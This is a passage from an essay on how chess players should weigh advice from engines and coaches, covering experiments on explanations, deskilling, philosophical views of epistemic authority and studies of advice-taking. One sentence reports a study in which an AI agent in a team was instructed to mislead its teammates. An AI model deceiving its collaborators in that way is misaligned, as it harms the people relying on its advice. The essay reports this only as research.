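Each set held only 12 to 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain was one more correct answer. The trial had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without AlphaZero's lines, and "correct" meant the move AlphaZero would play. It is unknown whether any of the four later won a game because of the training. Still, the trial suggests that an expert can learn an unfamiliar idea from a superhuman program through well-chosen examples. These four were unusually well equipped to do so, because world-class grandmasters, unlike 1600-rated players, can usually work out the purpose of a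 strange line.

### Whether reasons help beginners

The obvious way to help the 1600 player is to give a reason with the move. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (Das and Chernova, 2020) was an early test of this. Sixty non-expert players, divided into four groups, practised simple endgames against Stockfish on three consecutive days. They played nine games a day, and every group but the first got help in the middle three. The second group saw the best move highlighted, as in most chess apps. The third also got a one-sentence explanation, which the researchers' software generated from the largest terms in Stockfish's evaluation, such as king safety or a pawn about to promote. For the fourth group, the researchers added some human chess knowledge to the software, so the explanation could also mention a capture, a check or a coming checkmate.

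In the unaided games at the end, players who had seen only the highlighted move did no better than players who had practised alone. Adding reasons taken from Stockfish's evaluation made no significant difference. Only the group whose reasons included the human additions won significantly more than the first two groups, but it was not significantly ahead of the group with Stockfish's reasons alone. With about 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the other kinds of help. The method is also dated, because it relied on the named terms of Stockfish's old handwritten rules, and the neural network has no such terms.

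The reasons that helped were simple. A beginner who hears that a move leads to checkmate learns what to look for next time, which she would not learn from a coloured square.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested whether the content of an explanation matters. They taught online participants two basic chess tactics, the fork (one piece attacks two at once) and the pin (a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it). When a participant made a mistake in a practice puzzle, the program recommended a move. One group got only the recommendation. A second also got an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third got an explanation they could apply to other positions, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." All participants then attempted test puzzles without help.

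The researchers scored people on both speed and accuracy. The average test score was 0.129 after useful explanations, 0.102 after empty ones and 0.110 after none. Useful explanations led to significantly higher scores than empty ones, but the difference between useful explanations and none was not statistically significant. The group given empty explanations had scored significantly better during practice than the group given none, but its score fell by about a fifth once the help stopped. These results come from 70 people, after the researchers discarded 163 of 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or full of guesses, so they are less certain than such precise averages might make them seem.

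Shymanski and colleagues also asked participants how satisfied they were and how well the program had explained its moves, and the answers did not differ significantly between the groups. People who had read "This move is the most advantageous" ten times rated the explanations about as highly as people who had learned what a fork was. Das and Chernova's players were better judges, since the group given the fullest reasons also reported the most progress. A learner's feeling that an explanation was good is therefore weak evidence that she learned from it. This matters more now that language models can produce a fluent reason for any move, because a learner who can't recognise an empty explanation will probably struggle to notice a false one.

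In both experiments, people supplied the part that seemed to help. Das and Chernova added the chess knowledge by hand, and Shymanski and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves. Neither experiment included a human teacher, who could have asked the pupil what she had been trying to do.

### What training with programs can cost

Players who all study with the same programs may end up playing the same way. Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier research linking the use of AI in board games to convergence on fewer patterns, and other work in which professional Go openings changed quickly after AlphaGo and then stabilised. These findings can be consistent with the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues measured, because they compared sequences of moves over the whole board. Players who use a few favourite corner patterns, but combine them in different orders and different corners, will still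 produce games that nobody has played before.

Players' convergence on the openings that programs recommend hardly matters to an amateur. She plays the recommended opening because it is good, and her opponent soon forgets the theory. But convergence has led some professionals to look for second-best moves.

A more worrying possibility is that players lose the ability to think without help. Ján Markoš, who played for Slovakia for many years, writes in *Šachům vládnou stroje už dávno* (2026; "Machines have ruled chess for a long time") that players now hardly try to work out answers for themselves. Many coaches would agree, and one player in the experiment by Poulidis and colleagues admitted to getting lazy. But these are impressions, and professional Go players' unaided moves got better, when they should have got worse if relying on programs had generally weakened the players' own judgement.

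The best-known measurement of such a loss comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system that marks suspected polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The centres then took part in a trial that randomly decided, by date, which examinations would use the system, so the researchers could see how the doctors did without it. In the three months before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without the system.

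Six percentage points is a large drop in a detection rate, and the doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. However, the before-and-after comparison was observational. The two periods had different patients, and no group of doctors worked without the AI throughout. The centres also carried out far more examinations in the second period, nearly 1,400 including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more hurried. In examinations with the AI switched on, the detection rate was about 25 per cent, which is also below the rate before the system arrived. Loss of skill can explain that only if the AI made up for no more than about half of the loss, whereas a busier schedule or healthier patients could have lowered the rates both with and without the AI. The study does not settle how much skill the doctors lost, if any, but it gives a good reason to run a trial in which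 some doctors never get the AI.

Another difference from the Go evidence is that the doctors saw the system's marks while they were looking. Go professionals consult a program at home, then play competitive games for hours without it, several times a month. Help during a task could plausibly weaken a skill while feedback between unaided attempts strengthens it, although comparing two such different professions can't prove this. The club player can apply the idea by writing down where she thinks she went wrong after a game before she turns the engine on.

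### What a human teacher still supplies

None of the research described here compares how much pupils improve with a human coach and with an engine. The case for the coach rests on a few measured gaps in what programs offer and on a good deal of professional opinion.

Learning from a program has two measured gaps. The first is practice against human mistakes. Chess computers did not teach their owners to punish blunders, so Gaessler and Piezunka recommend, in INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Can Improve Human Performance*, that people who train with AI also practise with human partners. A coach can be that partner, but so can any club player. The second gap is verbal explanation. Beginners shown only the best move learned nothing measurable beyond what ordinary practice taught, and explanations seemed to help when they named something the learner could look for again. A competent coach gives such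 explanations all the time and, unlike the software in those experiments, can first ask a question to find out which reason the pupil is missing.

The rest is opinion, though often plausible. Studer says that teaching should fit the pupil's level, and that helping Carlsen gain another 20 points takes a different skill from explaining basic checkmates to a novice. Coaches also say that they choose what pupils work on next, keep them going after a bad tournament and stop them from buying too many books on one opening. Any of this could be worth more or less than 11 rating points. This kind of help also matters less as players get stronger. The Go records suggest that professionals who already know how to study can use an engine's unexplained corrections to improve by themselves.

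Even Studer's proof of concept, though sensible, is a lenient test of a coach. The successful pupils may have been talented, or may have been people who would have worked hard with any coach, and a coach's website doesn't list the pupils who didn't succeed. If the club player wants to know whether her grandmaster can get her to 1800, she should ask about everyone who came to him at 1600 three years ago, including those who gave up.

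## How much weight to give an adviser who is usually right

When the club player asks what became of a coach's former pupils, she is checking his track record. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists this among five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between two disagreeing experts when she can't judge the subject herself. The other four are the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, credentials and ratings, and signs of bias. The club player can apply all five to Stockfish and her coach, but some are more helpful than others.

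### Finding the better adviser

A layperson usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or whether they support the conclusion. Goldman suggests she may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. He warns that a quick, polished manner may come only from practice at debating. This test works better in chess than in a courtroom, because the objections are moves. The player can enter each reply her coach proposes to the sacrifice and see what Stockfish plays against it. If he runs out of replies, that is evidence against him. Some of the lines will end with a lost queen, which she can recognise without help. The coach explains his move far better than Stockfish does, but that is little evidence of whose move is stronger.

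Counting the experts on each side can mislead. Suppose X asserts some claim H and Y agrees. Goldman shows that together they shift the odds on H by the product of two ratios:

[P(X asserts H | H true) / P(X asserts H | H false)] × [P(Y agrees | X asserts H, H true) / P(Y agrees | X asserts H, H false)]

If Y repeats whatever X says, Y agrees equally often whether H is true or false, so the ratio on the right is 1 and Y's support adds nothing. The same is true if Y copies X only 40 per cent of the time, as long as whether Y copies doesn't depend on whether H is true. For example, ten grandmasters who recommend the same opening move may all have taken it from one engine. Stockfish's developers train its network on data from the Leela project, so agreement between those two engines is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated programs, but it is still some evidence because the two search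 differently.

The grandmaster title is a credential that summarises a track record, since players earn it mainly through tournament results. Bias matters more in other fields than in chess. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The club player's coach may have written a book on the quiet line, which is worth knowing but hardly decisive.

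Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a layperson can get, but to compile one she would have to mark answers to questions she can't answer. He replies that some questions become easy later. Saying in the year 2000 whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130 takes special knowledge, but on the day anyone there can look up and see. A club player who can't judge a chess move can still see the result of the game a few hours later, and rating lists collect thousands of results against opponents who were trying to win, whereas a juror listening to two rival expert witnesses has no comparable record.

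Stockfish's record shows that it is better than a human coach at finding strong moves. A player still has to decide how far to trust it when she or her coach disagrees with it.

### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose a machine correctly answers 95 per cent of questions with two possible answers, such as whether a certain endgame is a win for White or a draw, and a player correctly answers 65 per cent. Assume also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. In 100 questions, the machine is right and the player wrong about 33 times (0.95 × 0.35 ≈ 0.33), and the player is right and the machine wrong about 3 times (0.05 × 0.65 ≈ 0.03). The machine is therefore right in about 91 per cent of their disagreements.

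A grandmaster who is right 85 per cent of the time does better, but when he and the machine disagree, the machine is still right 77 per cent of the time. If the player has independently reached the same answer as the grandmaster, the machine is right 64 per cent of the time.

These numbers are easier to follow as odds. Before anyone objects, the odds are 19 to 1 that the machine is right. The player's disagreement divides them by 65/35, or about 1.9, and the grandmaster's by 85/15, or about 5.7. Together they divide the odds by about 10.5, leaving them at 1.8 to 1 in the machine's favour.

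Multiplying the two humans' contributions is valid only if their errors are independent, and a pupil's errors are rarely independent of her coach's. The grandmaster taught the player, so she will probably misjudge the positions he misjudges. The table holds everyone's overall accuracy fixed and varies only how often the player is wrong when the grandmaster is wrong.

| Who disagrees with the machine | How often the machine is right |
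|---|---|
| Player | 91 per cent |
| Grandmaster | 77 per cent |
| Both, with independent errors | 64 per cent |
| Both, if the player shares half of the grandmaster's errors | 71 per cent |
| Both, if the player shares 70 per cent of the grandmaster's errors | 77 per cent |

In the last row, the player's support is almost no evidence that the grandmaster is right. She now agrees with him about 71 per cent of the time when he is right and about 70 per cent when he is wrong, so Goldman's second ratio is almost 1.

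In all these cases the machine is still more likely to be right. When two grandmasters agree against it, whose advice the player should take can depend on how many errors they share. If each grandmaster is right 85 per cent of the time and they err independently, the machine is right in only 37 per cent of such disagreements, and she should follow the grandmasters. If one shares half of the other's errors, the machine is right in 65 per cent, and she should follow the machine.

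Most chess positions offer more than two reasonable moves, which makes agreement between humans stronger evidence that they are right. Suppose there are five candidate moves, only one of them right, and everyone's mistakes are spread evenly and independently over the other four. When the player and the grandmaster pick the same move against the machine, the machine is right only 31 per cent of the time, because two people who are both wrong will seldom choose the same wrong move. Real mistakes are not spread so evenly or independently, since a natural-looking recapture may tempt every human.

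Even if the machine's errors fall exactly where the player can catch them, the machine is right in most of their disagreements. It is wrong on 5 questions in 100, while she is right on 65. If she gets all five of those questions right, she is still wrong on 35 others that the machine gets right, so the machine is right in 35 of their 40 disagreements, or 87.5 per cent. With the same overall accuracies, no other overlap between their errors would give a lower figure.

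Those accuracies are averages over many questions, but she has to decide about particular ones. She may be right half the time about strange pawn sacrifices and nearly always about a rook ending she has studied for a month. If her errors and the machine's are independent, she should override it only when she is more reliable than it is on the question at hand. If she is right about such endings 97 per cent of the time and the machine 95, she wins 63 per cent of their disagreements. If she is right 90 per cent of the time, which would feel like mastery, she still loses about two in three.

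### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what a person should do with her own reasons once she has recognised a better judge. On the preemption view, which Linda Zagzebski defended in a 2012 book, she should replace them with the authority's verdict. On the total evidence view, she should add the verdict to her own reasons and give it the weight it deserves.

In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) says she wrote her book to defend belief on authority against the modern assumption that the ultimate authority over the self is the self. She had the teaching authority of the Catholic Church in mind, among other things, but her definition is broader. According to *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she counts an object or even a strategy as an authority if a conscientious person would let it stand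 in for their own attempt to find the truth. A chess engine could therefore be an authority under her definition.

Her main argument comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and rests on the authority's track record:

1. The authority answers questions of this kind correctly more often than I do.
2. If I always adopt its answer, I will be right as often as it is.
3. If I weigh its answer against my own reasons, I will sometimes reach a different answer, and because I am less reliable, I will usually be wrong when I do.
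4. So I should let its answer replace my reasons.

Popowicz, in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, puts the third step in terms of confidence. Suppose an authority is 78 per cent sure of something I doubt. If I give my doubts any weight, I will end up less than 78 per cent sure, and so further from the estimate of the authority, who is most likely to be right.

The total evidence view, which Jennifer Lackey and Christoph Jäger both support, treats an authority's verdict as evidence, often very strong evidence. My own reasons are evidence too, unless they are worthless or the authority has already taken them into account. A rational belief should rest on all the evidence I have, so I should combine the two. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, places Lackey among those who think preemption is never the right response, and himself among those who accept it in some cases, for instance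 when I have no idea what the answer is and know that the authority is highly reliable.

A simple calculation shows why the track-record argument is attractive and where it goes wrong. A player who is right 65 per cent of the time and weighs her opinion correctly against a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time will follow the machine on every question, because her opinion never outweighs its answer. She is right as often as someone who preempts, but she knows more about when to be careful. The machine is right 97 per cent of the time when they agree and 91 per cent when they disagree, whereas the preemptionist is 95 per cent confident in both cases. The difference is useful if the player can act on it, for example by letting the engine run for another ten minutes on the positions where she disagrees. The third step of the track-record argument is therefore false of people who weigh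 their opinions correctly. It is true of people who give their own opinions too much weight, and experiments on advice suggest that there are many of them.

Jäger also objects that an authority who doesn't know my reasons can't have taken them into account, and illustrates this with a story told by the philosopher Józef Bocheński. As a trainee pilot, Bocheński calculated a route for a long flight that took him past a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the trip by heart, called this nonsense and told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, without giving reasons. Bocheński obeyed. The instructor seems not to have known Bocheński's reasons, which seem to have been good ones.

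One reply from defenders of preemption is that a good authority has usually considered my reasons already, so adding them to its verdict would count them twice. Jäger answers that "the authority believes this partly because of r" is a different reason from r itself, and may support the belief further. I think this answer helps less in chess than in general. If a player likes a move because it attacks the queen, Stockfish has certainly examined that attack, so she should not raise her confidence a second time for having noticed it.

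The other reply, by Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, is that a question falls outside an authority's domain when I have an equally good method of answering it. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight and I look up at a clear sky and see none, I may trust my eyes. Jäger objects that, absurdly, the astronomer would also lose her authority over the question if I looked up and did see the comet. Both sides let the observer believe what she sees, so their disagreement hardly matters to her.

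Lackey's own objection concerns people who choose their authorities badly. Someone raised among extremists may sincerely judge that their leader is more likely to be right than she is, and under preemption she must then discard the doubts that might free her. Jäger points out that this objection works only against accounts on which believing someone to be an authority is enough to make him one. On his own account an authority must be in a better position to know, but he concedes that this doesn't help the person who has made the mistake. Weighing offers her some protection. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of AI agents ranked items for survival on the Moon, and in some teams one member was given the worst possible ranking and told to mislead the others. Those teams did only slightly worse, probably because the majority filtered out the bad advice. But a group that filters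 advice this way can also dilute the advice of its best member, as the paper's title suggests.

Jäger also doubts that preemption suits every purpose for which people consult authorities. In an earlier paper, *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), he calls it a "Hobbesian approach". A good teacher wants pupils to see which of their reasons were good and where the others went wrong, rather than discard them all and adopt her conclusion. According to Popowicz, Zagzebski answers that true beliefs and beliefs that reflect all one's reasons are both good, but that truth should come first when one can't have both. The club player can use both replies at different times. If she needs only the right answer to a question about an endgame, she can adopt the engine's. When she is studying, she should keep her own reasons, because her purpose is to find the faulty one.

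### What the adviser does not know

Much of this dispute depends on whether the adviser has the same information as the person advised. The philosopher of science Ned Hall distinguishes two kinds of expert in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), which discusses what makes chance a guide to belief. A database expert knows more than I do, while an analyst expert is better at judging what a given body of evidence supports but may lack some of my evidence.

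They call for different kinds of deference. With a database expert who knows everything I know and more, I can simply adopt her probability:

P(A | the expert's probability for A is x) = x

With an analyst, I should adopt the probability she would give if she had my evidence, E:

P(A | E, and the expert's probability for A given E is x) = x

I should tell the analyst about E if I can, and then follow her advice. Otherwise, I have to estimate how E would change her answer.

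Stockfish is close to being both kinds of expert on which move is stronger. Once the player has entered the position correctly, including details such as castling rights, she has no relevant information that the program lacks. Her opinion still counts for a little as a separate calculation, which is why agreement raised the figure to 97 per cent, but preemption and total evidence almost always lead to the same move here.

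She does have evidence about Saturday's result. She knows that she plays badly with less than five minutes left, that her opponent has just written an article about this sacrifice, and that a draw would win her the tournament. Stockfish takes none of these facts as input, and even a program adjusted to individual players will not account for the article.

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared predictions by formula with predictions by clinicians in the 1950s, gave the standard example of such evidence. A formula gives a 90 per cent probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would abandon the 90 per cent estimate, however good the formula's record.

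The broken leg justifies an override because it is a definite fact, the formula doesn't include it, and its effect is large and obvious. A prediction that is 90 per cent likely to be right drops below 50 per cent only if the new fact is more than nine times as likely when the prediction is wrong as when it is right. For a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time, the factor is 19. A broken leg has a factor far above that, but the player's ordinary opinion had a factor of only 1.9 and the grandmaster's 5.7.

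The club player can use this to test her own reasons for overruling Stockfish. "My king looks unsafe" is not a broken leg, because Stockfish has already analysed the king's position. "I left out a pawn when I set up the position" clearly is one, because the program has then analysed the wrong position. "I have never won a game in which I sacrificed a pawn" falls in between. Stockfish doesn't have this information, and it bears on her result, but it may rest on only three games. Meehl warned that people who look for broken legs find too many, so she would do well to write down beforehand what would count as one.

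### A rule for deferring to AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies the two views to computer systems. He accepts that some AI systems may qualify as authorities, but argues that preemption is even riskier with them than with people. Users who see a program succeed repeatedly may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. A program gives no sign of hesitation when a question is beyond its ability, and it may give no reasons to replace the ones its user has given up. A doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis in this way has no grounds for it that she understands.

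This criticism applies only partly to chess engines. If Stockfish ranks the sacrifice first after ten seconds, the queen exchange after thirty and the sacrifice again after two minutes, the player can see that the choice is close or difficult. She can also run Leela on the same position. But neither engine gives reasons for its choice, which is as much a problem in chess as in medicine.

Lange's own proposal is that the user should defer by default and withhold or reconsider her deference under any of four conditions:

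- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The player can use the list almost as it stands. Stockfish has no track record on what a 1600 player should try against a nervous junior. Engines have known weaknesses in certain kinds of position. If Leela disagrees with Stockfish, she should look again. The last condition covers Meehl's broken leg.

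Lange presents this as a total evidence view, in which the system's output is added to the user's own reasons. But if none of the four conditions holds, the user defers and her own reasons don't affect the answer, which is also what a preemptionist would recommend. Preemptionists allow exceptions too. Zagzebski discusses a doctor whose advice has always been sound until he tells a patient to take 4,000 pills, and she agrees that the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority. The two rules will therefore lead to the same decisions in most cases.

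I can find two differences that matter in practice. First, the player has to keep thinking about the position after she has seen the program's answer in order to notice that she has a reason the program lacks. Someone who has set her own reasons aside may never notice. Lange hopes that this continued thinking will keep experts from losing their skills. The drop in polyp detection among the Polish doctors is some reason to worry about such a loss, but no evidence so far shows that his rule would prevent it. Second, if outputs really are contributory reasons, the player's confidence should rise when she agrees with the program and fall when she disagrees. Lange's rule doesn't cover this, because it deals only with believing something or its opposite.

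It is also stricter than the arithmetic. A grandmaster who is right 85 per cent of the time is not comparably reliable to a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time, so his disagreement doesn't meet the third condition. But his disagreement lowers the machine's chance of being right from 95 to 77 per cent, which more than quadruples its chance of being wrong and is a good reason to check.

Keeping one's reasons matters more for someone who has to explain a decision to others than for a club player, who doesn't have to explain her moves to anyone except perhaps her coach. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, distinguishes a strong form of deference to experts from a weak one and argues that only the weak form is appropriate in English courts, or wherever reliance on an expert can be publicly justified.

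### Whether a program can be an authority at all

Some philosophers deny that a program can be an expert or an authority on its own. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions. On this view, nobody has a duty to believe a program merely because it is accurate. But a person who uses the system properly can form a hybrid with it, and the hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. A grandmaster analyzing with Stockfish would be a good candidate, while a 1600-rated player who just accepts its suggestions probably would not, although she sees the same moves.

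Popowicz's account of authority leads to a different objection. He holds that authority comes from a shared practice, such as medicine or physics, with its own methods for answering its questions. An authority is someone who can take part in the practice and so give others access to what it produces. According to the objection, medicine looks for causes while medical AI finds statistical correlations, so the AI works by a different method from the one that gives doctors their authority and should remain one of their tools.

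The danger raised in the objection is real. Suppose hospital records show that pneumonia patients with asthma die less often than others because doctors send them straight to intensive care. A program trained on the records could correctly predict that these patients will survive. If a hospital then used the prediction to send them home, some of them would die. The program reliably predicted what happens under existing treatment, but the hospital needed to know what would happen if it changed the treatment.

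Other philosophers reply that reliability is enough. Lange cites Rico Hauswald, who argues that some AI systems can be epistemic authorities, and Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, who argue that trust in medical AI depends on reliable outputs and does not require transparency. Most people who use a thermometer don't know how it works, and it has no understanding of fever. For someone deciding what to do, it seems perverse to prefer an adviser who understands more but is wrong more often.

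I find this reply convincing for decisions, as long as the record covers the decision in question. The asthma case doesn't refute it, because the program had no record of recommending treatments. Engines are in a better position than medical programs here, since their records consist of moves they made and the games that followed. Whether Stockfish understands chess doesn't affect how strong its move is, but it may affect whether anyone can learn from the engine, and Jäger's pupils would be right to want an adviser who can discuss their reasons.

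But Stockfish earned its record by choosing every move itself. For Saturday, the club player needs to know how players of her strength score when they take one move from the program and then play on alone.

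## How players respond to advice better than their own judgement

A player who is right 65 per cent of the time should normally follow the advice of a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time when the two disagree. In experiments, people often don't follow such advice, even when they know the adviser is much stronger.

### Measuring the effect of advice

In most of these experiments, a participant answers a question alone, sees the adviser's answer, and answers again. The first answer lets researchers distinguish players who switched to the engine's move from those who already meant to play it.

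If the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate how much weight the participant gave the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the club player puts White's winning chances at 50 per cent, her coach says 70, and she settles on 55. She has moved 5 points of a possible 20, so the weight she gave his advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored him, and 1 would mean she adopted his figure. A group average doesn't show how individuals responded, because an average of 0.5 could come from everyone moving halfway to the advice or from half the group copying it and half ignoring it.

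If answers are simply right or wrong, the weight says nothing about whether the participant was wise to follow. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, therefore sort disagreements into four outcomes:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Followed good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rejected bad advice |
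| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

From the table we can calculate the share of good advice a person took and the share of bad advice she rejected. Someone who never changes her mind scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, and someone who always copies the adviser scores the reverse. A person with good judgement about advice scores well on both. The table leaves out disagreements in which the person and the adviser are both wrong, which are common when a question has more than two possible answers.

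### Tournament players and a much stronger adviser

*When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025) reports an experiment with 102 players at chess tournaments in Lebanon in summer 2023. Each player judged 20 positions from real games, choosing an evaluation of −2.4, −0.7, +0.7 or +2.4 pawns for each. They had eight minutes for ten positions, then saw an adviser's answers to the same ten and had four minutes to revise their own. The researchers picked one of each player's 40 answers at random and paid $10 if it was right, so each right answer was worth 25 cents on average.

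Both advisers were human. One was an International Master (the title below grandmaster) rated 2335, who had judged 75 per cent of the positions correctly. The other was an unrated casual player who had judged 15 per cent correctly, less than random guessing would give. Every player got advice from the master for one set of ten positions and from the casual player for the other. About half the players knew which adviser they were getting, and the rest knew only that it was equally likely to be either.

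The players who had ratings averaged 1490, which was 845 points below the master. A player with that average rating would expect to score less than one point in a hundred games against the master, and the gap is wider than the nominal one between Carlsen at his peak and Stockfish. Yet when players knew that the advice came from the master and disagreed with it, they kept their own answer about half the time.

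Bouacida and colleagues compared the results with a simple rule: follow the adviser if the adviser's average accuracy is higher than your own, and otherwise ignore the advice. For players who didn't know who was advising them, the rule used the average of the two advisers, 45 per cent. These are the results for the positions on which the master gave the advice:

| | Weaker half of players | Stronger half of players |
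|---|---|---|
| Right before advice | 32.9 per cent | 41.2 per cent |
| Right after advice | 42.5 per cent | 50.8 per cent |
| Right if they had used the rule | 72.5 per cent | 72.8 per cent |
| Gain forgone | 30.0 points | 22.0 points |

The weaker and stronger halves of the players each improved by 9.6 points. This was about a quarter of the gain available to the weaker players and about 30 per cent of that available to the stronger players.

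The weaker players kept their own answers less often than the stronger ones did. When players disagreed with an adviser they knew to be the master, the weaker half kept their own answer 47 per cent of the time and the stronger half 53 per cent. When they didn't know who the adviser was, the figures were 64 and 80 per cent. These counts give little support to the suggestion in Lancaster University's *Why don't we listen to experts?*, a summary for general readers, that a readiness to listen may be what made the better players better. The weaker players lost more mainly because the answers they kept were worse. If everyone's errors were independent and evenly spread over the wrong options, the master would be about six times as likely as a weaker player to be right in a disagreement, but only about four times as likely as a stronger one.

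Weaker players also lost some points by compromising. In 12 per cent of their disagreements with the known master, they moved towards his answer without adopting it, which stronger players hardly ever did. With four fixed options, a compromise can be right only if the player and the master were both wrong. Compromising often makes sense when the answer is an estimate, such as a winning probability.

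The researchers had not originally planned to calculate the forgone gains, because they hadn't expected players to ignore so much advice. They had planned to test whether good advice narrows the gap between weak and strong players, and they found no significant effect. But the test could reliably detect only a difference of about six percentage points or more, so a smaller narrowing remains possible.

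It is also unclear why players held on to their answers. Neither a questionnaire about their desire for control nor the difficulty of the position predicted whether a player would do so. Writing down an answer first may have committed them to it. They may also have been overconfident, though the rating system should give tournament players, even those without a rating, a fair idea of how they compare with a master.

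The experiment used an engine only to supply the correct answers. Bouacida and colleagues chose human advisers partly because chess players have treated computer analysis as the gold standard since Deep Blue beat Kasparov. A player who defends his opinion against a master may drop it at once when Stockfish disagrees. Lancaster University applies the finding to AI advice in fields such as medicine and engineering, which the experiment did not test.

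### Machine advisers in games

People sometimes neglect advice from a machine that plays better than they do. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019), 529 online participants played a game in which three diners repeatedly split a restaurant bill. In each round, each diner orders a hot dog or a lobster. The lobster always earns more points for the person who orders it, but all three do better if everyone orders hot dogs than if everyone orders lobster. The other two diners were programs that mostly copied the participant's previous order, so she had to work out how often they would still order a hot dog after she had ordered lobster. If she moved the mouse over an "AI adviser", it recommended a dish.

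The best version of the adviser recommended the better dish 78 per cent of the time, and a deliberately faulty version 60 per cent. The participants managed 59 per cent alone or with advice, so most would have lost nothing by copying even the faulty version. On average they followed the adviser in only about a third of rounds. (A coin toss between two dishes would match the advice half the time, so the figure presumably includes many rounds in which they never looked.)

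Before the training, Schaffer and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with games of this kind, and afterwards they tested what participants actually knew. People who claimed more familiarity scored lower on the test. They also said they trusted the adviser more, yet followed it less. Knowledge, as measured by the test, had no direct effect on how often people followed the advice. The researchers favour illusory superiority as the explanation, meaning that participants thought the adviser was good but believed they were better.

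Careless answering could produce a similar pattern. Someone who agrees with every statement on a questionnaire will claim to know the game and trust the adviser, then do badly on the test and mostly ignore the advice. Schaffer and colleagues removed people who gave identical answers throughout, but kept other inattentive participants because real users are often inattentive. Either way, a player saying she trusts an engine is poor evidence that she uses it.

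In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate, write their moves in secret and reveal them together. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) used CICERO, Meta's superhuman Diplomacy program, to advise 41 people over twelve games. On each turn, players were randomly assigned to receive suggested moves, suggested messages to other players, both or neither. Novices accepted 32.6 per cent of the suggested moves and experienced players 6.4 per cent. Both groups accepted few of the suggested messages.

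These rates overstate how much advice the players ignored. The program issued new advice each time a player sent a message, so a single turn could add several unaccepted suggestions to the count. Players also borrowed from suggestions they hadn't formally accepted, for example by sending a proposed message in their own words. Turns with both kinds of advice went best on average, and turns with only message advice went badly. In five games in which novices had both kinds, only one novice was eliminated before the end, although three or four of a game's seven players usually are.

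The experienced players probably had good reason to reject the messages, because earlier research had found that humans were still better than CICERO at negotiating. They probably had less reason to reject the moves, since CICERO itself won eight of the twelve games. But it sometimes recommended attacking a country with which the player wanted an alliance. A veteran who ignored that advice may have had plans that the advice didn't account for, and the acceptance rate doesn't distinguish such players from those who rejected advice out of pride.

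In both of these games the machine was at least as good as the typical player. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) paired 21 chess players with Maia, set to play like a 1500-rated human, and the players had to guess how strong it was. Each pair played hand and brain, and before every move the player chose whether to name the type of piece or make the move. The players' ratings ran from 400 to 2200, so Maia was far stronger than some and far weaker than others.

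Players mostly stayed in the same role. Their eyes wandered more over the board before a switch, and the next move tended to be weaker. The switch may not have caused the weaker move. *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess* (Yang), an account of the first eight players by one of the researchers, reports that they switched more in complicated positions, where people make more mistakes anyway.

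According to Yang, both novices and advanced players had little trust in their partner, Maia. That was reasonable for a player rated 2200, but a player rated 400 was distrusting a stronger partner. Players who won trusted Maia more than players who didn't, though one game is weak evidence of a partner's strength. When Maia made an unexpected move, some players took it as a sign of deeper insight and others found it annoying. A player who can't judge the move has little basis for choosing between those reactions.

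### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known psychology findings about how people treat advice from machines seem to contradict each other. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people chose between a statistical algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were especially reluctant to use it, even if they had seen it beat the human. People also lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the person after the same mistake. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that lay people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

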